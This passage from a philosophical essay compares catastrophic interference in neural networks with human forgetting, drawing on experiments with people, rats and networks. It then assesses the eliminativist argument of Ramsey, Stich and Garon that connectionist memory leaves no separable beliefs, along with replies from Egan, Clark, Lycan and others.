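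Practising "orange" is no reason to forget "banana", so this effect, known as retrieval-induced forgetting, fails the test for side changes. However, the effect is fairly small, and the forgotten words are closely related to the practised ones. Someone who can't recall a word in one memory test may also recall it in another, so the experiment is better evidence that memories compete during recall than that any were lost.

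### Cases of massive forgetting

Mirman and Spivey (2001) looked for conditions in which people forget more like networks do. They suspected that catastrophic interference comes from learning a pattern that covers many items, and so should also affect people who learn that way. Their participants learned lists of paired nonsense syllables, and those given pairs that followed a pattern had significantly more interference than those given arbitrary pairs. A learner who treats each pair as a separate fact may therefore be better protected than one who looks for what the pairs have in common.

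*Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Todorov, 1994) found that learning to move in new circumstances could also undo what people had learned about moving in earlier ones, though under some conditions people seemed immune. The researchers concluded that a motor skill may go through consolidation that makes it harder to disturb. Human learning is therefore not always protected, but knowing how to make a movement is different from believing that something is true, and the two may depend on different memory systems. HM's type of amnesia, for instance, spares mirror drawing.

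Rats provide a more complete case of overwriting. French and Ferrara (1999), in *Modeling time perception in rats*, trained 15 rats to expect food 40 seconds after a sound began. Each rat got a pellet the first time it pressed a lever after the 40 seconds were up. On occasional trials without food, the researchers recorded when the rats pressed most, which showed when they most expected to be fed. After 14 days the researchers changed the interval to 8 seconds for 10 days, then back to 40.

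The rats adjusted each time, but having learned the 40-second interval before did not help them relearn it. French and Ferrara cite earlier work in which rats took as long to relearn an old interval as to learn a new one, even after repeated switches. But after 25 sessions in which food sometimes came at 8 seconds and sometimes at 40, the rats pressed most at both times, and after further training on one interval they could quickly return to the other. An ordinary network with 18 hidden units behaved in much the same way.

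Food had stopped coming at 40 seconds, so the rats had good reason to stop expecting it then. Surprisingly, they also seem to have kept no record of the old interval. A person who learns that a shop now opens at ten can usually remember that it used to open at nine.

The loss of a first language is perhaps the most striking human case. Pallier and colleagues (2003) tested eight adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French-speaking families between the ages of about three and eight. The adoptees were no better at recognising Korean sentences than French people who had never been exposed to the language, and brain scans showed no distinctive response to it. Losing a language means losing thousands of words and the ability to combine them, a much larger change than the one in the example of Henry's nap.

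But the adoptees had gone without Korean for many years, so disuse rather than French may explain some or all of the loss. They may also have kept some knowledge that would show only when they relearned the language, as happened with the arithmetic network. Choi, Cutler and Broersma reported in 2017 that Korean adoptees in the Netherlands made better progress with Korean speech sounds than Dutch people who had never heard the language as children.

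### The same lessons for people and networks

These studies used different material from the network experiments, so the amounts of forgetting are hard to compare. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, gave people and networks the same task. About 200 adults had to work out which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and the number of branches in the other, but nobody told them this. They learned from 400 trials with feedback, then took a test without feedback that used new trees and mixed the two gardens at random.

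One group had 200 trials with the first garden and then 200 with the second. For another group, the garden varied at random from trial to trial. A network trained in separate blocks fell to chance after each switch, but it mastered both gardens when they were mixed. People, by contrast, did better on the final test after training in two long blocks than after training on a random mixture. This was true even on trials where the garden had just changed, although the blocked group had experienced only one change in training. After mixed training, people were more likely to let leafiness affect their choices in the garden where only branches mattered.

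But the two groups scored about equally well when the rules depended on leafiness and branches in combination, which made the rules hard to put into words. In a further experiment with the original rules, long blocks most helped people who had tended to sort the trees by leafiness and branches before training. Flesch and colleagues then gave the network a similar starting point by first training another network to represent the trees this way. As with McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks, this reduced forgetting, though here a good deal remained.

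Other experiments have found that people benefit from learning one thing at a time. Dekker (2021), in *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, reports that training on one rule at a time helped people combine the rules later, but did not help networks. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024), people read 200 short stories set in one of two places, each with its own typical course of events. People learned better when the stories were grouped by place, while the researchers' models learned better when they were mixed. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, found that mixing two tasks hindered people more when the tasks had similar structures. However, mixed practice often helps people learn sports skills and mathematical concepts.

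A network with shared weights can be made to learn as people do in the garden task. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) changed an ordinary network in two ways. They added "sluggish" units, which carry over some of the signal from earlier trials, so that frequent switching blurs the two tasks together. They also added a learning step that strengthens the links between each task's cue and particular hidden units. After training in blocks, the two tasks produced patterns of hidden activity at right angles to each other, so by the overlap formula, learning one does no damage to the other. People's success at the garden task therefore doesn't show that they store the two rules in separate places.

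In *Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks*, Ans, Rousset and colleagues tracked interference while people learned one sequence after another. It closely resembled the interference in their own pair of networks, which used pseudo-rehearsal, so people's slower forgetting is not a sign of an entirely different kind of memory.

### Lumpers and splitters

Under other conditions, people's forgetting looks much more like an ordinary network's. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, asked 305 people to learn where six imaginary plants grew on a circular map of a planet, in summer and in winter. Each plant had its own summer location, but a single rule linked the seasons. For example, every plant's winter location might be 120 degrees clockwise from its summer one.

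Participants then learned about six new plants. The rule stayed the same for one group, changed by 30 degrees for a second, and changed by 180 degrees for a third. Finally, the researchers retested everyone on the original plants, without feedback on the winter locations. Each person had a matching network that received the same questions in the same order.

A small change in the rule made the second task easier to learn than a large change did, but it caused more interference afterwards. After the 30-degree change, networks had lost the old rule and applied the new one to all the old plants. After the 180-degree change, they returned easily to the old rule. The two tasks used the same patterns of hidden activity after a small change, and patterns at right angles to each other after a large one.

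People showed the same tendency in a weaker form. They were more likely to apply the second rule to the original plants after a small change than after a large one. But individuals differed sharply. After the small change, 47.5% of the people who had learned the second rule kept using it for the original plants, and the rest mostly went back to the first rule. Holton and colleagues call these groups "lumpers" and "splitters".

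The two groups also differed in other ways. In the table, an accuracy of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| After a 30-degree change of rule | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in winter accuracy on first meeting the new plants | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy for summer locations in the first task | 0.60 | 0.67 |
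| Correct about which half of the study a plant first appeared in | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Lumpers were better at anything the rule could help with, while splitters had better memories for individual plants. The researchers produced a similar contrast in networks by changing the size of the random starting weights. Networks with small starting weights found a compact solution and lost the old rule entirely. Networks with large ones relied more on the distinctive features of each plant and had only about a 20% probability of using the new rule on the old plants. Holton and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, rehearsal and networks with separate modules, but none of these matched the splitters as well as large starting weights did. They had no recordings of brain activity, so the likeness between people and networks is only in behaviour.

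The lumpers may not have forgotten anything. Nobody told participants that a new task had begun, so a lumper might reasonably have revised a belief, concluding that conditions on the planet had changed and that the latest rule now applied to every plant. But if this were the whole explanation, we might expect a 180-degree change to produce at least as many lumpers, and it produced fewer. Perhaps such a large change suggested that the new plants were a different kind. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because nobody asked participants what they thought had happened.

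Even if the lumpers did lose the old rule, they may have lost only one belief. "Winter locations are 120 degrees clockwise from summer ones" is a single generalisation, and someone who replaces it will give different answers about all six plants. Those changes follow from the new rule, so they are not separate losses. Extending a rule learned from new plants to old ones is unwarranted if nothing suggested that the old ones had changed. In general, counting wrong answers doesn't show how many beliefs were lost, because many wrong answers can come from losing many beliefs or from losing one that supported the rest.

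### Are word lists anything like beliefs?

A participant who learns that "dax" goes with "regal" on the first list acquires a belief, but a trivial one. Nothing else they know supports it, they have no use for it outside the laboratory, and they learn it alongside other pairs that are easy to confuse with it. McClelland and colleagues made a similar point about the network version of the experiment, arguing that arbitrary pairs in arbitrary lists have little to do with structured knowledge. Someone's belief that kangaroos are marsupials, by contrast, is connected to what they know about pouches, Australia and mammals, and they could probably work it out again if they forgot it.

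However, a belief about where Henry's keys are is more like a word pair. The location is arbitrary and changes often, and the same cue ("keys") has had many different answers. People who park in the same car park every day can easily confuse yesterday's space with today's for the same reason. Lists are therefore a reasonable model for beliefs about arbitrary and changeable matters, but a poor one for beliefs supported by much else that a person knows.

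Even with material chosen to cause confusion, people forget much less abruptly than an ordinary network does, and the memories that weaken tend to be those that resemble the new material or share a cue with it. Someone who learns that the keys are in the refrigerator may find it a little harder to remember where they were yesterday, but will not forget who wrote *Hamlet*. The exceptions mostly involve movement, years without practice, or a rule that covers many cases. So people come close to gaining and losing beliefs one at a time.

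None of these experiments tested a wide range of a person's unrelated beliefs before and after they learned a single fact. The main reason to think people keep these beliefs is that they learn new facts all day, and they would soon notice if each one made them lose even a few old beliefs at random.

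## Does interference show that standing beliefs are not separable?

Ordinary networks often lose old answers when they learn something new, and people mostly don't. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue from interference, since they never retrained Network A, but the later experiments suggest an argument in the spirit of theirs:

1. When a network keeps everything in shared weights, learning one thing changes unrelated old answers.
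2. So such a network cannot gain or lose one standing item at a time.
3. So its standing items are not separable states.
4. Human memory is a network of this kind.
5. So people have no separable standing states.
6. Only separable states could be beliefs.
7. So people have no beliefs.

The experiments support the opening claim for ordinary training, though rehearsal and some other methods prevent most of the damage. Experiments on networks are not enough to establish the rest of the argument.

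### Interference depends on the learning rule

In the three-weight memory, the delta rule damaged the old answer while teaching a new item, but a different update taught the same item and left the old answer unchanged. Both updates began from the same weights, so the damage depended on the learning rule as well as the weights.

Interference under one learning rule shows that this rule fails to separate the stored items, not that they are inseparable. The story of Henry's nap requires only that a single belief can disappear, and the "cannot" in the argument is a much stronger claim than the experiments support.

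One could reply that a possible change doesn't matter if the system never makes it. That seems fair when only an engineer with a record of every old input could calculate the change. It is less convincing when a network rehearses its own old answers, because the safer way of learning is then part of the system.

The argument does work for a memory that has run out of room, but McCloskey and Cohen's network had room for all the sums.

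### Turning the argument round

The critics pointed out that people learn single facts without massive retraining. They could accept all of the argument's claims about networks and reject only the claim that human memory is such a network.

Ramsey and colleagues replied that their thesis was only conditional. They wrote that "we win by default" if the models are wrong, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true.

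That rule holds for the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. But if human memory does not work like Network A, the opposite conditional, "if human memory works like Network A, everyone has beliefs," is also true by the same rule. The interesting claim in the 1990 paper is that such networks would give us a *reason* to deny that there are beliefs, and a conditional that is true merely because its first part is false does not support that claim.

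The reply also costs an eliminativist a great deal. Nothing follows about people unless their memory really is a network of the right kind, and interference is evidence that it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start out thinking this is 50% likely. Suppose also that such a network would have a 5% chance of retaining old knowledge as well as people do, and that rival accounts of memory would give people's retention an 80% chance. After observing how well people retain things, we should lower the 50% to

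0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 6%

If interference in these networks were milder, and the chance of human-like retention were 60% instead of 5%, the result would be about 43%, but there would be much less reason to say that the networks can't change one item at a time. More severe interference strengthens that claim but weakens the claim that people are like the networks.

An eliminativist might switch to a model that forgets less, such as a fast memory joined to a slow one that rehearses. Such a model fits people better, but its answers change roughly one at a time, so the eliminativist would lose the evidence from interference. The case against beliefs would then have to rest on how the model stores or uses its knowledge, as it did in 1990.

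Network A may also be a poor stand-in for human memory because feed-forward networks may be too weak to explain even short-term memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is one of the two main lines of reply to Ramsey and colleagues. If it is right, we can infer little from the absence of beliefs in these networks about networks that could do what people do.

### Does a belief need a part of its own?

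Egan criticized a different part of the argument. On her reconstruction, Ramsey and colleagues begin with the fact that Network A has no distinct part that represents any one proposition. They infer that the representation of a particular proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network does. They conclude that folk psychology, which says that particular beliefs do play causal roles, would be false of anyone whose memory worked this way.

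Egan accepted the fact about Network A but rejected the inference. She argued that the conclusion follows only if a representation needs its own distinct part of the network to have effects, and that Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for this. In her view, they needed to show that distributed representations have no effects at all. This seems to slightly miss their complaint, which was that many weights take part whenever the network answers a question, and each helps to encode many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask *which* proposition had an effect. Even if every representation has effects, there is still a problem in explaining which belief led Inspector Clouseau to his conclusion.

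Her comparison with the sickle-cell gene has a similar limit, because that gene is a different piece of DNA from, say, a gene for eye colour. The example shows that a distinct state can be made of something that looks arbitrary at a lower level, but not that two distinct states can be made of the same thing, as shared weights would require.

Radio is a better example. An antenna picks up many stations as a single changing voltage, and no part of the wire carries only one of them. Yet one station can go off the air without affecting the others, and a receiver can play any station alone, because the stations use different frequencies. If two frequencies are too close, the listener hears both stations, which engineers also call interference. So a state can be distinct without having a part of the system to itself, as long as something keeps it from overlapping with the others.

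Egan went on to argue that folk psychology has no view about how beliefs are realised. Children can competently explain people by their beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they think a belief must be a distinct structure in the brain. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, posed a related dilemma. If propositional modularity requires only that something in the brain implements our beliefs, then common sense may well be committed to it, but no network could refute it. If it requires the brain's machinery to be divided up as our beliefs are, a network could refute it, but there is no good evidence that common sense requires this.

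The obvious worry is that these views require too little for something to count as a believer. Egan thought that behaving like a believer isn't enough, because if Martians moved someone's body by remote control, that person's behaviour would not come from their own beliefs. But she held that only cases this fantastical would clearly show folk psychology to be false. Philosophers have argued against purely behavioural accounts of belief using the example of a robot that runs on an enormous table listing what to do in each of hundreds of millions of situations. Nobody controls this robot from outside. Egan could say that it lacks internal states with the right causes and effects. But if those states need not match any structure that a science of its workings would recognise, it is hard to say exactly what the robot is missing.

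Interference could also threaten folk psychology without any appeal to Martians. One of Egan's own examples of a folk-psychological generalisation is that someone who believes p, and comes to believe that if p then q, will normally come to believe q. Suppose people forgot most of their unrelated beliefs whenever they learned something. A traveller who knew there was snow in the mountains, and then heard that snow makes the train late, might lose her belief about the snow as she learned this, and so not conclude that the train will be late. If this happened often, the generalisation would be false of these people, whatever their beliefs were made of.

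On Egan's view, therefore, evidence about answers is still relevant, but evidence about storage is not. Judging by their answers, people can gain or lose one belief at a time fairly well, but a network trained in the ordinary way may not be able to.

### Which belief was at work?

One-at-a-time change is only part of what Ramsey and colleagues required. They also thought that one of Clouseau's beliefs could be at work while another was not. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel presented a network as a counterexample to the claim that distributed storage rules this out. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted, although no discrete part of the network realises that representation.

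Ramsey answered that the model has some features that are causally discrete and others that are distributed, but none that are truly both.

The four-weight memory can help to judge whether the two properties exclude each other. Suppose it should output 1 for the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and 0.5 for the input (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Starting from zero, the delta rule adds one list of numbers for each item:

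| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added for the item with output 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Added for the item with output 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resulting weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both records use all four weights. But when we ask the question whose answer is 1, that question's record contributes 1 and the other record contributes 0.125 − 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.125 = 0, so the answer comes entirely from one record.

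Ramsey could object that the two records exist only in our description, since the memory contains four numbers that we could divide in endless other ways. We could, but the inputs give us a reason to prefer this division, because under it each record affects only its own answer. So distribution and separate causal activity are compatible, though Ramsey may have been right about Forster and Saidel's particular network.

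The example works because the two inputs do not overlap. In the three-weight memory, they do. After the careful update, its weights were (1, −0.75, 0), where the 1 came from the old item and the −0.75 from the new one. Given the new item's input, (0.6, 0.8, 0), the memory produces the correct answer of 0, but only by adding 0.6 from the old record to −0.6 from the new one.

This memory nevertheless changes one item at a time. It gained the new item without changing its old answer. It could also lose the old item alone, since setting all three weights to zero would change the old answer from 1 to 0 and leave the new answer at 0. A memory can therefore meet every requirement of the story of Henry's nap and still lack the separate causal activity that Clouseau's inference requires. This part of the 1990 argument would hold even if a network showed no interference.

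### Testing Clouseau

Neither toy memory makes inferences, so neither can be in Clouseau's position. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a test that could apply to a system that does make inferences. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

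In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objected that the test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Perhaps Clouseau reached his conclusion using only his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in his inference.

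Removing beliefs in combination doesn't show whether Clouseau used the train belief, the hotel belief or both. In all three cases, he might still draw the conclusion if he lost just one of the beliefs, and he would stop if he lost both. A network adds a further problem, because deleting one item may disturb the other or damage the network's ability to reason. Clark's test can't be run unless each belief can be removed on its own without these side effects.

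A better test would intervene during the inference, before the unused belief can be used instead. Researchers have done something like this with a small feed-forward network that receives two pairs of symbols and has to decide whether both pairs match or neither does. A person might compare the symbols in each pair and then compare the two results. To test whether the network did the same, the researchers looked for patterns of hidden activity that carried the result for each pair. They replaced one pattern with the corresponding pattern from a run on different symbols, then checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were following that procedure. It did so every time, although each result was distributed over many hidden units.

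The network had just worked out these results, so they are closer to occurrent thoughts than to standing beliefs. Still, a similar experiment could provide evidence about Clouseau. Suppose a researcher replaced the state carrying his information about the train and kept everything about the hotel as it was in the original run. If Clouseau no longer suspected the butler, that would be evidence that his belief about the train had contributed to his suspicion.

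But finding such states is informative only if there are limits on how the researcher may look for them. If any mathematical relation between the network's activity and the steps of a procedure is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network can be matched to every procedure, so a match is not evidence of anything. Allowing only simple, linear relations avoids this, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly. The same problem applies to the hidden records that critics of the 1990 paper hoped to find, because someone will always find them if the definition of a record is loose enough.

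Common sense may not always require a definite answer about which belief caused an action. Suppose Henry opens the refrigerator to get his keys, believing that they are in the refrigerator, on its top shelf, and next to the milk. Most people would accept any of these beliefs as the explanation and would not suppose that only one can have been the real cause. It is more plausible that common sense requires a definite answer when the beliefs are as different as Clouseau's.

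### Beliefs as dispositions

Critics also suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that a belief in Network A might be a pattern of activation across its four hidden units. "Dogs have fur", for example, produces activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 percent, and every other proposition produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern can't be a standing belief, because the network has it only while processing that input and can have only one pattern at a time.

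The critics next suggested that the standing belief is the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and in the same way Network A is always disposed to produce the pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur". This matches the traditional distinction quite well, with the disposition as the standing belief and the pattern as the occurrent one.

Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the disposition lasts but objected that it isn't discrete. While the network responds to one proposition, it is also disposed to respond in certain ways to others, and they saw no clear sense in which those other dispositions do or do not play a part in that response. They argued that the state responsible for one disposition is functionally inseparable from the state responsible for another.

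This reply concerns causal activity, and it doesn't show that a network can't gain or lose dispositions individually. In a memory without hidden units, we can even say what each disposition amounts to in the weights. Suppose we count an item as believed if the output for its input k is above 0.9. The memory then has the belief whenever

w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + w₃k₃ > 0.9

If we think of each possible set of weights as a point in space, the points that satisfy this condition are those on one side of a flat boundary. Each item has its own boundary. Gaining one belief while keeping the rest means crossing only that belief's boundary, and there is always a route that does this if the inputs are independent. Interference happens when the learning rule moves the weights along a more direct route that also crosses another boundary.

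The same picture bears on another complaint in the 1990 paper, that the networks which believe dogs have fur have nothing in common describable in terms of units and weights. Networks without hidden units do have something in common, because their weights all satisfy the same simple inequality. Hidden units make the boundaries curved and complicated, so there may be no useful description of this kind for networks that have them. But networks can also resemble one another in their activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with different structures on the same task, the networks developed strongly similar patterns of activation. It also describes Shea's proposal that content belongs to clusters of such patterns, which researchers could compare across networks.

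The remaining objection is about causal activity. Two dispositions can depend on the same underlying state, yet one can have an effect when the other doesn't. Copper conducts both heat and electricity because of its mobile electrons. If a cook burns her hand on a copper handle, that is because copper conducts heat, not because it conducts electricity. We can tell from what happened which disposition mattered, even though both depend on the same electrons.

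A defender of dispositions can say that Clouseau has two standing dispositions, one to think of the train and one to think of the hotel. If only the thought of the train occurred to him, and that thought led him to suspect the butler, then he exercised only the first. This distinction can't be applied to Network A, which takes in one proposition, gives one verdict and stops. It could be applied to a system in which one activation pattern leads to another, even if all the system's dispositions depended on the same weights.

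But people often rely on beliefs that never cross their minds, such as Clouseau's belief that a closed hotel doesn't take guests. To say that someone used such a belief, a defender of this answer would need to find some unconscious activity that corresponds to it. Finding out whether there is any requires studying how the system works, because counting its mistakes after it has learned something new won't show whether the activity exists.

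### How much interference would be too much?

In the argument, separability is all or nothing, but interference comes in degrees. Even whether a network represents something may be a matter of degree. In his 1994 review, Stich asked when a network in training begins to represent a pattern, and whether it represents the pattern more as its answers improve. He noted that representation has no such degrees in theories of sentence-like mental symbols, where a symbol is either there or not.

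Requiring no interference at all would be too strict, since people would fail too. A natural alternative is to ask how likely an unrelated belief is to disappear each time the system learns something. If this probability is always ε, then the chance that an old belief survives n new facts is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Someone who learns 20 facts a day learns 7,300 in a year. The chance that an unrelated belief would last the year depends heavily on ε:

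| Chance of losing an unrelated belief, per new fact | Chance that it survives the year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93% |

With a risk of 1 in 10,000, learning a fact would leave 99.99% of the other beliefs in place. An observer would say that the system had gained one belief and kept the rest. Yet more than half of its old beliefs would be gone within a year. So a system can forget disastrously over time even if each change comes very close to the common-sense ideal.

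This makes some of the results for language models look different. If each of the 1,000 facts that Lin and colleagues taught their model did the same proportional damage, the total losses of 89% with full finetuning and 11% with sparse updating come to about 0.2% and 0.01% per fact. Nobody knows whether the damage was spread so evenly. If it was, then even full finetuning left nearly everything in place at each step, and what it lacked was the ability to go on doing so. (A risk of 1 in 10,000 would also be invisible in most single-fact tests, since a test of 1,000 old answers would usually find none lost.)

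The story of Henry's nap is about a single change. If he lost one unrelated belief in a thousand, that would hardly seem a reason to say he never had separate beliefs. But we also ordinarily expect people to remember things for years while they go on learning, which requires a far lower rate of loss with each change. A network that fails only this longer test has an unreliable memory, but it would be odd to conclude that it had no beliefs to remember.

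The pattern of the losses matters as well as their size. If the losses were scattered at random, they would look like ordinary forgetting. They would be stronger evidence against separate beliefs if certain unrelated items always changed together, however the system learned or forgot them. If nobody could ever stop believing that the keys were in the refrigerator without also ceasing to believe that *Hamlet* was by Shakespeare, we would have reason to think that what we ordinarily count as two beliefs was one state, even if no other belief ever changed. The penguin experiment came closer to this than most, since the network's answers about other animals all moved in the same direction, but training on mixed material separated them again.

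### From no separable states to no beliefs

Even if human memory turned out to have no separable standing states, as the eliminativist argues, it wouldn't follow that there are no beliefs. We could be wrong about how beliefs are stored and still be right that they exist, just as Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move but right that there are planets.

Stich came to think that this was the weakest part of the argument he had helped to make. Eliminativists often write as though "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly everything common sense says about beliefs, and refers to nothing if nothing fits. He pointed out that most of our theories probably contain a few mistakes, so if a few mistakes were enough to make a word refer to nothing, almost nothing we now believe in would exist. The philosopher William Lycan favoured the opposite view, on which "belief" refers to a real kind of inner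 state that only a mature psychology will fully describe, and which may have few of the properties we expect. On Lycan's view, discovering that beliefs are inseparable would teach us something surprising about beliefs, rather than show that they don't exist.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon answered Lycan in a footnote. By his standard, they said, we might as well conclude that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen, so the truth must lie somewhere between the two views. Stich later withdrew this answer because he had come to think that there is no correct theory of reference to settle such cases. He concluded that the claim "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false.

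Even on a less drastic view, the argument must show that separability is so central to belief that nothing without it could count as a belief. The examples of Henry and Clouseau show only that people find separate beliefs easy to imagine. Stich remarked in his 1994 review that philosophers, himself included, had tried to settle by reflection alone what ordinary people think about belief. He wrote that if the argument depends on what ordinary people think, somebody will have to do serious empirical work.

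The evidence may have a more modest use. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, argues that eliminativism was at its core a view about method, about when a science should revise, replace or retire its psychological concepts, and that claims about what does not exist come later, if at all. On that reading, a psychologist who found that memories in some domain always changed together could stop counting them individually in that domain and still say that Henry believes his keys are in the refrigerator.
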